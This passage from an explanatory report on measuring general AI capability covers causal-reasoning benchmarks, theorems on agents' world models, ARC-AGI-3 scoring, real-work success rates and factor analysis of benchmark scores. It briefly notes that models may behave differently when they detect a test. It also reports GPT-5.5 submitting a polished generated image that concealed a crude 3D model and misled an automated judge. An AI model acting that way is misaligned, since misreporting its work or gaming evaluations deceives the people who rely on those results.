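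Scores are lower on open-ended counterfactuals. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. These have no single right answer, so GPT-5.4 graded each response on whether its causal links held together and whether it covered the important mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.3. Using an OpenAI model as the judge may have favoured GPT-5.5. The score for causal links measures only whether the response states each link clearly, so a well-argued but wrong response could score well.

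### What a high score shows

If a test has good controls, a high score shows that the model can reason about causes once somebody has set up the problem. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder supplies the causal structure and all the necessary numbers, so it measures only how well a model carries out the reasoning. The doctors with the kidney-stone data had no such help, so somebody had to suspect that stone size mattered, check whether the records included it, and realize that it had influenced the choice of treatment. Correct answers also don't show whether the system contains a causal model.

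*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two kinds of task. In the first, agents could collect data and run experiments, but the question already named the comparison to make. Claude Opus 5.5 got 98% of the simpler questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%. In the second, agents had 15 experiments to find a repair for a failing production system and explain the cause. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 17% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in fewer than 4%.

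A low score on questions can also mislead someone choosing an agent for repairs. With the same scaffold as those two models, GPT-6 Astra answered only 62% of the simpler questions correctly, yet it was the best at repairs, succeeding in 43% of cases. The scaffold was probably part of the reason for the low score, because on the harder questions Astra scored 41% with it and 77% with a simpler one.

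## Testing for a causal model through action and exploration

GPT-6 Astra repaired broken systems better than the other tested agents despite its low score on causal questions, so an agent may know more about causes than its answers suggest. Researchers can find out whether an agent has a causal model by working backwards from its choices or examining its internal computations.

Many researchers say they are looking for a "world model", a term that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes as loosely defined. It can mean a predictive model, which gives the probability of each result of each action, or a causal model, which can also give correct answers after someone has changed part of the environment.

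### Why an adaptable agent must know what causes what

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must learn a causal model to make good decisions after a wide enough range of changes. They measure decision quality by regret, which is how much less the agent gains on average than the best possible decision-maker. If an agent has no regret after any of the changes, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram, with its probabilities, of everything that affects the agent's success.

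The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects its reward but not the environment. Forecasting the weather fits this description, but steering a ship doesn't.
- No single decision is best however the environment behaves.
- The changes include altering any variable from outside, and random mixtures of such alterations.
- The agent knows which change has happened but can't practise in the changed environment.
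- Whoever reconstructs the diagram knows which variables exist and what reward each outcome brings.

The proof finds the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a sailor gains 1 point for sailing in calm weather, loses 1 for sailing in a storm and gets 0 for staying in port. A tester wants to know what the sailor believes about the barometer from the first section. In that example, storms occur on 10% of days and pushing the needle doesn't affect them.

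1. The tester pushes the needle down and tells the sailor. A sailor who understands barometers still sails, because the chance of a storm is still 10%.
2. The tester offers the same choice again, but with a chance r of also creating an artificial storm (which is possible in a simulation), and gradually raises r.
3. The sailor switches to staying in port when the total chance of a storm reaches 50%.
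4. If s is the chance of a natural storm, the switch happens when r + (1 − r) × s = 0.5. A switch at r = 44.4% therefore means that s is 10%.

The tester repeats this with the needle pushed up. If s is again 10%, the sailor is deciding as if the needle has no effect on storms. A sailor who thought pushing the needle down raised the chance of a storm to 70% would have stayed in port from the start. Richens and Everitt apply the same method to every variable. It works in all environments except the rare ones where the numbers happen to cancel out exactly.

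Real agents make mistakes, so a second version of the theorem allows some regret. For small regret, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. The diagram may also miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer kinds of change to have learned less of the diagram. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment has to know how that treatment affects diseases and symptoms, but not how the hospital's heating works.

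A later paper, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the result to agents whose decisions do affect the environment. But nobody can certify a real system with the theorem alone, because that would require testing the system after every possible change.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent contains anything resembling a diagram. A huge table listing the right decision after every change would satisfy it, because somebody could calculate the diagram from the table. So a definition of AGI that requires a broad enough causal ability doesn't need to require a causal model as well, because any agent with that ability already has the information in the model.

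### Extracting a predictive model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem about agents that pursue many different goals in one environment. They assume that the probabilities of moving between states never change, that the agent can see the environment's whole state and get from any state to any other, and that it always makes the same choice in the same situation.

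A goal can consist of several sub-goals in a fixed order, and it can offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving any goal with up to n sub-goals is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem then limits the error of a model calculated from the agent's choices:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

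- P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given new state.
- P̂ is the estimate calculated from the agent's choices.
- n is the largest number of sub-goals, and must be more than 1.
- δ is the failure rate.

The proof estimates a probability from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 30% of the time, and the tester wants to find this number without touching the door. The tester offers the robot a choice of two goals for its next 100 pushes, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. The robot has to begin with a different action for each goal, so its first move shows which one it has chosen, and it doesn't have to make the 100 pushes. A faultless robot chooses the more likely goal, which is "more than k" up to k = 29 and "at most k" from k = 30. The switch at 30 out of 100 gives an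 estimate of 30%.

Each push counts as two sub-goals, and the opening move adds one, so n is 201. With a failure rate of 20%, the error is at most √(0.42 ÷ 160), or about 5 percentage points. If n were 10,001, even a robot with a failure rate of 90% would have an error of at most about 2 points. Success at long tasks is therefore better evidence of a predictive model than success at short ones. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model, because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely each result is.

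The guarantee is weak for rare events. If one push in a thousand broke the door, the same robot with a failure rate of 20% could misjudge that probability by 0.35 percentage points, more than three times its true value. It could treat the accident as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. An agent's general competence is therefore not enough to rule out rare disasters.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. They trained the agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. For goals with a depth of 50, the average error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. This shows that the method can work on agents that fail at some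 goals, but not that every competent agent acquires a model, because the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it.

Two 2026 papers develop this line of work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* covers robust decisions under uncertainty.

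### Why prediction is not enough

A predictive model contains some causal knowledge, since it covers the effects of the agent's own actions. But it can leave the causal links between other variables undetermined. Suppose an agent can jointly forecast tomorrow's air pressure and the position of a barometer's needle, whatever it does today. Those forecasts fit both a world where the pressure moves the needle and one where the needle moves the pressure. The agent can make excellent plans without knowing which is true, as long as nobody moves the needle by hand.

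Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They leave open how much causal knowledge is needed to pursue new goals. For a definition of AGI, this means that a system can handle a wide variety of requests in its usual surroundings and still lack the causal understanding it would need when those surroundings change. A test with many goals but fixed rules would not detect this lack.

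### Looking inside a game-playing model

Examining a system's internals can reveal knowledge that its behaviour doesn't show, for example because the system plans badly. The best-known study of this kind used Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs. As Richens and Everitt describe it, Li and colleagues trained a small language model in 2022 to predict legal moves. They gave it only lists of moves, but found a representation of the board in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

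Finding such a pattern doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers usually detect the pattern with a probe, a small program trained to read the board from the activations, and the probe may be working out part of the board itself. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations to match a board with one disc changed. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even when that position could not have come from its training games, so the model was evidently using the representation.

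Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence can be circular. Anyone who expects sensible moves after an edit is expecting the system to cope with a change, and under the 2024 theorem that ability already implies a causal model. They are right that the result shouldn't be assumed, but the edited model could have produced nonsense and didn't. A more serious limitation is that the representation describes the current position, which falls short of a full model of how moves change the board.

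### Good predictions from a bad map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) tested the Othello models by replacing some of their chosen moves with other legal ones and letting them continue. A model trained on artificially generated games still played almost perfect games, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. Strong players reach only a small share of the possible positions, so the second model had probably learned what good games look like without learning the rules.

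Their main example was taxi routes in New York. They trained models on sequences of turns through the city's streets and asked for routes between pairs of places that were not in the training data. They then tested whether a model had learned the street map by comparing how it treated different drives that had reached the same corner and had the same destination. A model with a sound map should treat these drives alike, because the same continuations are legal for each.

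One model, trained on random drives, scored 100% on this test when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn. When they compared longer continuations, it scored 50%, because in half the cases it accepted a route after one drive and rejected the same route after another drive that had ended at the same corner. A tester who checked only the next turn would have concluded that the model had learned the city's map perfectly.

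Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did a similar experiment with planets. They trained a model on orbits until it predicted the planets' paths accurately. They then gave it a small amount of new data and studied how it extrapolated, on the theory that a learner with little data falls back on its underlying model. If the model had discovered Newton's mechanics, the forces it predicted should have followed his law of gravity. Its predictions instead fitted a law that made no physical sense.

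This failure matters because researchers can use a law of force to make predictions that they can't make from a list of orbits, such as what would happen if the sun were twice as heavy. Vafa and colleagues also found that models that did worse on such probes did worse when researchers trained them further for new tasks that depended on the same underlying world model.

All these models were small or specialized, so the results don't show that current general models have the same defects. They do show that accurate predictions are not proof of a sound model. The Othello results also agree with the first theorem in one respect, since only the model with more varied experience coped with detours.

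### How ARC-AGI-3 works

An agent that can act has an advantage over one that only reads records, because it can change something itself and observe what happens. The ARC-AGI series, created by François Chollet and run by the ARC Prize Foundation, now tests this ability. The first two versions used static puzzles, in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most scores on the first version stayed below 20% until 2024, and that the winning competition entry on the second reached only 24% in 2025. The winner of the 2026 competition, announced on 4 December, scored 91.25%.

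ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and no stated goal. It has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning and then win. Each game has several levels, and later levels add new objects or rules. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, the organizers use 55 for their own evaluations, and another 55 are reserved for the competition.

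The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each completed level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Because the ratio is squared, blind trial and error scores close to zero. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. An agent that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, which can make up for a lower score on another, but *VISTA* (2026) explains that an agent's score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. A perfect overall score therefore requires finishing every level.

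Sources describe the human baseline differently. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses the "upper-median" human player. At launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, with no bonus for beating it. The organizers seem to have changed the rules, so early and late scores may not be exactly comparable. But the change probably explains little of the improvement, because every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

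### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

The standard setup lets the model keep notes between moves but discards the rest of its reasoning. A provider adapter, which uses the features of a particular company's software, also preserves the reasoning itself and summarizes it when it gets too long. The difference can be enormous:

| Model | Results reported | Standard setup | With preserved reasoning |
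| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not reported |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI itself ran GPT-5.6 Sol with preserved reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold improvement, but the two scores in the table differ by a factor of five, so they probably come from different sets of games.

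Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts results from general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark, but rejects those from software that contains knowledge of the games. That seems the right distinction for judging ability. Human players remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapter, which lets the model do the same, gives the fairer comparison with people, while the standard setup is fairer for comparing companies. An earlier test with Duke University shows why game-specific software is unacceptable. With custom software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the software's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

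ARC Prize's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra's main difficulty was keeping track of what it had already worked out, rather than working out the rules. In the standard setup, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% at the same settings. If working out the rules had been the main difficulty, extra effort should have raised the score in both setups.

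The low scores at launch may partly reflect models' trouble perceiving the games. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games in short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five. People also lost the efficiency advantage they had on the original games. The comparison is rough because the text versions couldn't reproduce the original logic exactly, but it fits the earlier finding that models reasoned better about visual puzzles presented as text.

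### What a perfect score shows about causes

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also reports that it built compact symbolic models of unfamiliar games, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state. These rules led to efficient play in games it had never seen, though they don't prove what the model computes internally. Such play is much stronger evidence of a usable causal model than a correct answer to a question from a familiar template.

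The games still test only part of causal understanding. They have few rules, every relevant object is on the screen, and the player can eventually discover anything that happens in the background. New levels add rules, but the player doesn't have to notice that an old rule has stopped working or explain which one. The score also combines exploration, inference, memory and planning, so a low score doesn't show which of them failed. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that ARC Prize itself regards ARC-AGI-3 as a limited evaluation in a closed environment and doesn't consider a saturated score proof of AGI. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

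### A test with one changed mechanism

The WorldTest protocol comes closer to what the theorems require. An agent first explores an environment freely, then takes a scored test in an altered version of it. AutumnBench applies the protocol to small grid worlds and tests prediction, planning and change detection. The same design could work for any simulated environment whose mechanisms the tester knows.

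Imagine a simulated greenhouse with invented parts. A lever opens a shutter, the light warms a stone, and the warm stone makes a dial rise and a flower open. The dial and the flower always move together, although neither affects the other. The test then has four steps:

1. **Explore.** The system gets a fixed number of actions, with no goal and no reward.
2. **Change one mechanism.** The tester disconnects the dial from the stone in half the runs and changes nothing in the other half.
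3. **Investigate.** In some of the runs the tester tells the system what has changed. In the others the system gets a few more actions to find out whether anything has.
4. **Answer.** The system does three tasks, and the tester scores each one separately.

For the prediction task, the system predicts what will happen when somebody pulls the lever. After the change, the flower opens but the dial stays down. For the planning task, it has to open the flower while keeping the dial low, which was impossible before the change. For the detection task, it reports whether a mechanism has changed and, if so, which one. The runs without a change are needed because a system that always reported a change would otherwise get full marks for detection.

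Telling the system about the change in some runs separates noticing a change from understanding its consequences:

| Before the change | After it, when told | After it, when not told | Likely weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Good | Good | None found |
| Good | Good | Poor | Noticing or investigating changes |
| Good | Poor | Poor | Knows what occurs together, not what causes it |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | Exploration, perception or memory |

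Results from one greenhouse would prove little, so testers need many unfamiliar environments with different structures, some presented both as text and as images. They should let the system keep its reasoning between actions. They should also test a simple program that learns only which things occur together, to confirm that it does badly after the change.

People should get the same number of actions and the same questions as the system. Testers can then repeat the test with different limits on the number of actions and plot both scores against the limit. A system that needs 500 actions to understand a greenhouse that people understand after 20 may still be useful in a simulation, where actions use few resources, but not in a factory where each experiment stops production.

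## Checking test results against real work

The tester who builds a simulated greenhouse knows every mechanism in it and what counts as a correct answer, which isn't true of most work. Lee points out that real tasks are often connected to other tasks and involve other people, that the goal can change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. For example, a manager might ask why customers are leaving without saying which customers to study, how far back to look or when to stop, and two managers might grade the same report differently.

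Benchmarks leave out most tasks like this because a program can't score them, which also makes them harder to use in training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has worked best in mathematics and coding, where software can check the answers. Models therefore improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark, and a rising score can overstate their progress at other work even without cheating or leaked questions. Models may also behave differently in ordinary use than when they detect signs of a test.

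### OpenAI's records of its own research

AI companies can check benchmark results against the work their own staff give to agents. In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs, the long computing jobs that produce a model, but in only 35% at launching them. They succeeded in 25% of cases involving inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments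 for training and evaluating models.

OpenAI described its method for estimating success in an earlier September post. An AI classifier, itself an agent, judged whether the coding agents had done what researchers asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. It updated the method for November, so some details may have changed.

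Leaving out uncertain outcomes can matter a lot, because vague tasks are probably the hardest to classify. Suppose one task in five has an uncertain outcome and agents succeed at 46% of the rest. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 37%, if agents failed all the uncertain tasks, to 57%, if they succeeded at all of them.

OpenAI also warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. At the published success rates, an agent whose tasks were 30% monitoring training runs and 70% writing inference code would succeed at 41% of them overall. With the proportions reversed, it would succeed at 63%, without having improved at either. That difference is almost as large as the rise from 23% to 46%. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of the problem, because the mix can also change among tasks of the same length. Changes in delegation could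 equally make the improvement look smaller than it is, if researchers gave better agents harder work.

An agent can be useful even if its unaided success rate is low. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help at least once. OpenAI's researchers evidently value the agents. When the company asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

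Such surveys measure what people think they would lose, which may differ from what the agents contribute. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can still need substantial correction.

According to Infobae, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Every task Anthropic measured had some human involvement. The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because the first is a share of Anthropic's work and the second is a success rate.

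### Naam's argument that benchmark horizons are far too long

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues from such records that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. His 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google compare with roughly nine hours and six hours inferred from benchmarks, which are 33 and 41 times as long. (Google published similar figures, for a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon.)

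An 80% horizon of 16 minutes may seem inconsistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. But a rough calculation with METR's type of curve, which predicts success from task length, gives almost the same result:

1. On a scale where each step doubles the length, the middles of OpenAI's two groups are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.
2. Between them, success falls from 46% to 35%, which lowers the log-odds by 0.46 for one doubling.
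3. Reaching 50% takes about a third of a halving from 2.8 hours, so the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours.
4. Reaching 80% takes about 3.4 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes.

The close match is partly luck, because this calculation uses only two unadjusted rates, while Naam adjusted his figure. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to small errors in those rates. It would be 28 minutes if the success rate on the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, and under seven minutes if the rate were 38%. The 50% horizon would stay between 2 and 2.4 hours in both cases.

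Much of the contrast therefore comes from using an 80% threshold. Even on METR's tidy tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. But the newer agents at OpenAI did worse than that on real work, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole gap.

Naam's adjustment makes the agents look better because it raises OpenAI's figure to allow for errors in their tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests. Removing impossible requests is fair, since no employee could complete them either. But ambiguous requests are a normal part of most jobs, and a good employee asks what the manager meant. Removing them is right for measuring an agent's capability, but not for estimating how well it would do the job. Naam describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the figures of 16 and nine minutes may not be a fair comparison between the companies.

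The benchmark side of the comparison is also an estimate. Naam infers the horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Claude Fable 5's interval on that index was seven points wide, which corresponds to a factor of 2.6 in the horizon. A measured horizon gives a smaller gap. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, has an 80% horizon of four hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The gap would presumably be wider for a newer model.

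Some of the remaining gap may come from how people are timed. METR times people who are new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates are for such experts, the gap could shrink from a factor of 33 to about three. If they are for a typical programmer, it needs no correction. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), argued that even if its measurements were off by a factor of 10, the trend would lead in under a decade to agents that could do many software tasks lasting days or weeks.

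The tasks also differ. METR chooses self-contained problems that it knows to be possible, whereas a researcher may give an agent a task it will probably fail because trying takes little of the researcher's time. Such tasks lower the success rate without showing that the agent is weaker. A better comparison would give the same agent both kinds of task, with the same people timing them.

Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks predicted. The two-rate calculation partly supports this. It puts the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and only about three minutes longer in October, while the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. But the 80% horizon is so sensitive to small errors that it is weak evidence about growth, and the tasks researchers delegated may also have changed.

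Naam's multiples of 33 and 41 are therefore much less certain than his general point that agents do worse on real work than benchmarks suggest.

### METR's tasks that need judgement

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on work that software can't easily grade. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

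METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Passing the bar apparently didn't require being useful to METR's staff, so a model could pass and still produce nothing they wanted.

These tasks are closer to a senior researcher's work than most benchmarks, but trends in their results are harder to measure. A researcher's idea of a good evaluation may change from year to year, and there is no obvious unit for how much better one design is than another. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Keeping the old designs and having the same judges rescore them alongside the new ones, without knowing which is which, would partly reduce these problems.

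### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that freelancers have already completed for pay, in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Each project has the client's instructions, any files the client supplied, and the freelancer's finished work.

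Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good, by the standard of what a paying client would accept. When the index came out, the best agent reached 2.5%. These are the newest results in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, less than eight months later:

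| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |

The Decoder reports a rate of 16.1% for Fable 5. Several stronger models have come out since, so the best current rate is probably higher. The gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is only five projects and could easily be due to chance.

Each agent got up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a graphics processor when the work needed one. The usual budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it is more expensive to run. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. These scaffold improvements were new, so the rise from 2.5% doesn't come from better models alone.

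An index of finished projects also omits some difficulties of real work, because the client has already decided what to ask for and the agent doesn't have to negotiate. It doesn't have a full human baseline either. A second freelancer wouldn't always match the first one's work, so 100% is too strict a standard for "human level". Giving some of the projects to other professionals would show how often they match it.

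The evaluators' main finding about grading was that an AI judge can agree with people on earlier models and still overrate newer ones. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until its scores for earlier models matched human scores of about 3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, more than twice what human evaluators gave them. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice that the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

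The Center still considers the judge useful for tracking relative progress, because it ranked the models in nearly the right order. But the judge overstated the pace of progress. GPT-5.5 automated about six times as many projects as the earlier models by the judge's scores, but only about twice as many by the human scores. OpenAI's classifier could have a similar bias, although it has the advantage of working only on tasks where OpenAI could find out what happened.

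The Remote Labor Index also can't produce a time horizon, because agents' success rate doesn't fall on tasks that take people longer. If anything, it rises slightly. An agent may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly, but it can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

### What a field check should record

A firm that wants to know whether an agent can do a job should take the next 200 tasks as they arrive, before anyone has decided which of them suit the agent. It can assign them at random to the agent or to employees, and record the following for both:

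- **The request**, in its original words, with a note of whether it was possible and whether a competent colleague would have had to ask a question first.
- **The human time**, estimated before work starts by someone who knows the project. The employees' actual times show how accurate these estimates are.
- **The result**, judged by the person who has to use it, preferably without knowing who did the work. That person should judge it again some weeks later, when hidden mistakes have had time to appear. Uncertain results need their own category.
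- **Human help**, including the minutes spent watching and checking the agent as well as correcting it.
- **Harm**, with the worst single failure described in full.
- **The system**, meaning the exact model, scaffold and permissions.
- **The cost**, including abandoned attempts.

Abandoned attempts can account for most of the cost of a task, for people as well as agents. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is the cheaper choice only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial of this measure, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% increase in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that didn't work. Six AI models had up to $10,000 per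 run, and their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to have made progress, but when METR checked their results, it found only random noise.

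## Checking whether the properties are separate and advance at different rates

A field check takes a lot of work because it records success, help, harm and uncertainty for every task. If systems that did well on one property always did well on the others, one benchmark score could stand in for all four, and much of that work would be unnecessary. Forecasting would also be easier if the properties improved at the same rate.

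### How factor analysis works

Psychologists use factor analysis to find out whether several tests measure one ability or more. Suppose pupils take tests in algebra, geometry, reading and spelling. If the pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on all four, a single number per pupil, called a factor, predicts most of the results. If algebra scores correlate with geometry scores, and reading scores with spelling scores, but the two pairs are only weakly correlated with each other, predicting most of the results takes two factors.

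The calculation starts from the correlations between the tests. A computer looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between pupils, then for a second sum that captures as much as possible of what is left. (Strictly, this is principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper counts only the variation that the tests share, so percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable.)

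In the simplest case, every pair of n tests has the same correlation r, and the first component captures this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

If every pair of five tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance in standardized scores. If the correlation is 0.875, it explains 90%. It explains 20% even when the tests are uncorrelated, so the percentage means little without the number of tests.

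### One strong factor in AI benchmarks

AI models' scores have a stronger common factor than people's. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that one general factor explained 66% of the variation among language models, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human samples. They suggest that the tests may have been more alike than those usually given to people, which would inflate the models' figure. People also get tired and lose concentration during long tests, which makes their scores less consistent.

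Newer studies found that a single factor explained even more of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) tested 156 models on 10 common benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used 19 models and five benchmarks, and found that the first component explained 90% and the second 7%. The second component separated basic arithmetic problems and programming from harder mathematics and science. By the usual rule, a component counts as a factor only if it explains more variation than a single test contributes, and this one explained about a third of that amount.

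The 90% figure depends on which tests were included. The same paper reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test. MMLU-Pro was not one of the five benchmarks, and including it would probably have lowered the percentage.

Not everyone finds a single factor. A 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found one large component and a second that was of borderline significance when compared with components from random data of the same shape. Models that score high on the second component are good at tasks for agents but bad at vision and mathematics. This may suggest that the ability to act over many steps varies separately from other abilities, but a borderline result from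 one set of benchmarks is weak evidence.

### How release dates create a common factor

A strong common factor doesn't have to come from a common ability. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmark scores correlate more strongly when they cover models released over a longer period. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 16 because both increase with age, but the correlation almost disappears among ten-year-olds.

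This effect could be large enough to explain the whole result. Suppose nine tenths of the variation in each of five benchmarks comes from the models' release dates, and the remaining tenth is unrelated from one benchmark to the next. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.9, and the first component captures (1 + 4 × 0.9) ÷ 5 = 92% of the variation. A researcher would find a dominant general factor, even though scores on different benchmarks would be uncorrelated among models of the same age.

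Real benchmarks are probably less extreme than this example, since models of the same age also differ in size and training quality. But it shows why a high percentage isn't enough to determine whether a developer could improve one ability without improving another. To find out, researchers would have to compare models of about the same age or first remove the effect of release date.

These studies mostly cover tests of capability, so the general factor they found is weak evidence that capability, reliability, autonomy and causal understanding are a single property.

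The Princeton study is better evidence about reliability because it measured reliability directly, though in only 15 models. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models generally had better calibration, robustness and safety, but often lower consistency. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but by less than their advantage in accuracy would suggest. Calibration and safety have improved noticeably over the years, while consistency and discrimination (whether an agent is more confident when it is right) have improved little. So reliability may itself be several properties, and a model's accuracy is a poor guide to some of them.

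### Whether enough accuracy makes reliability redundant

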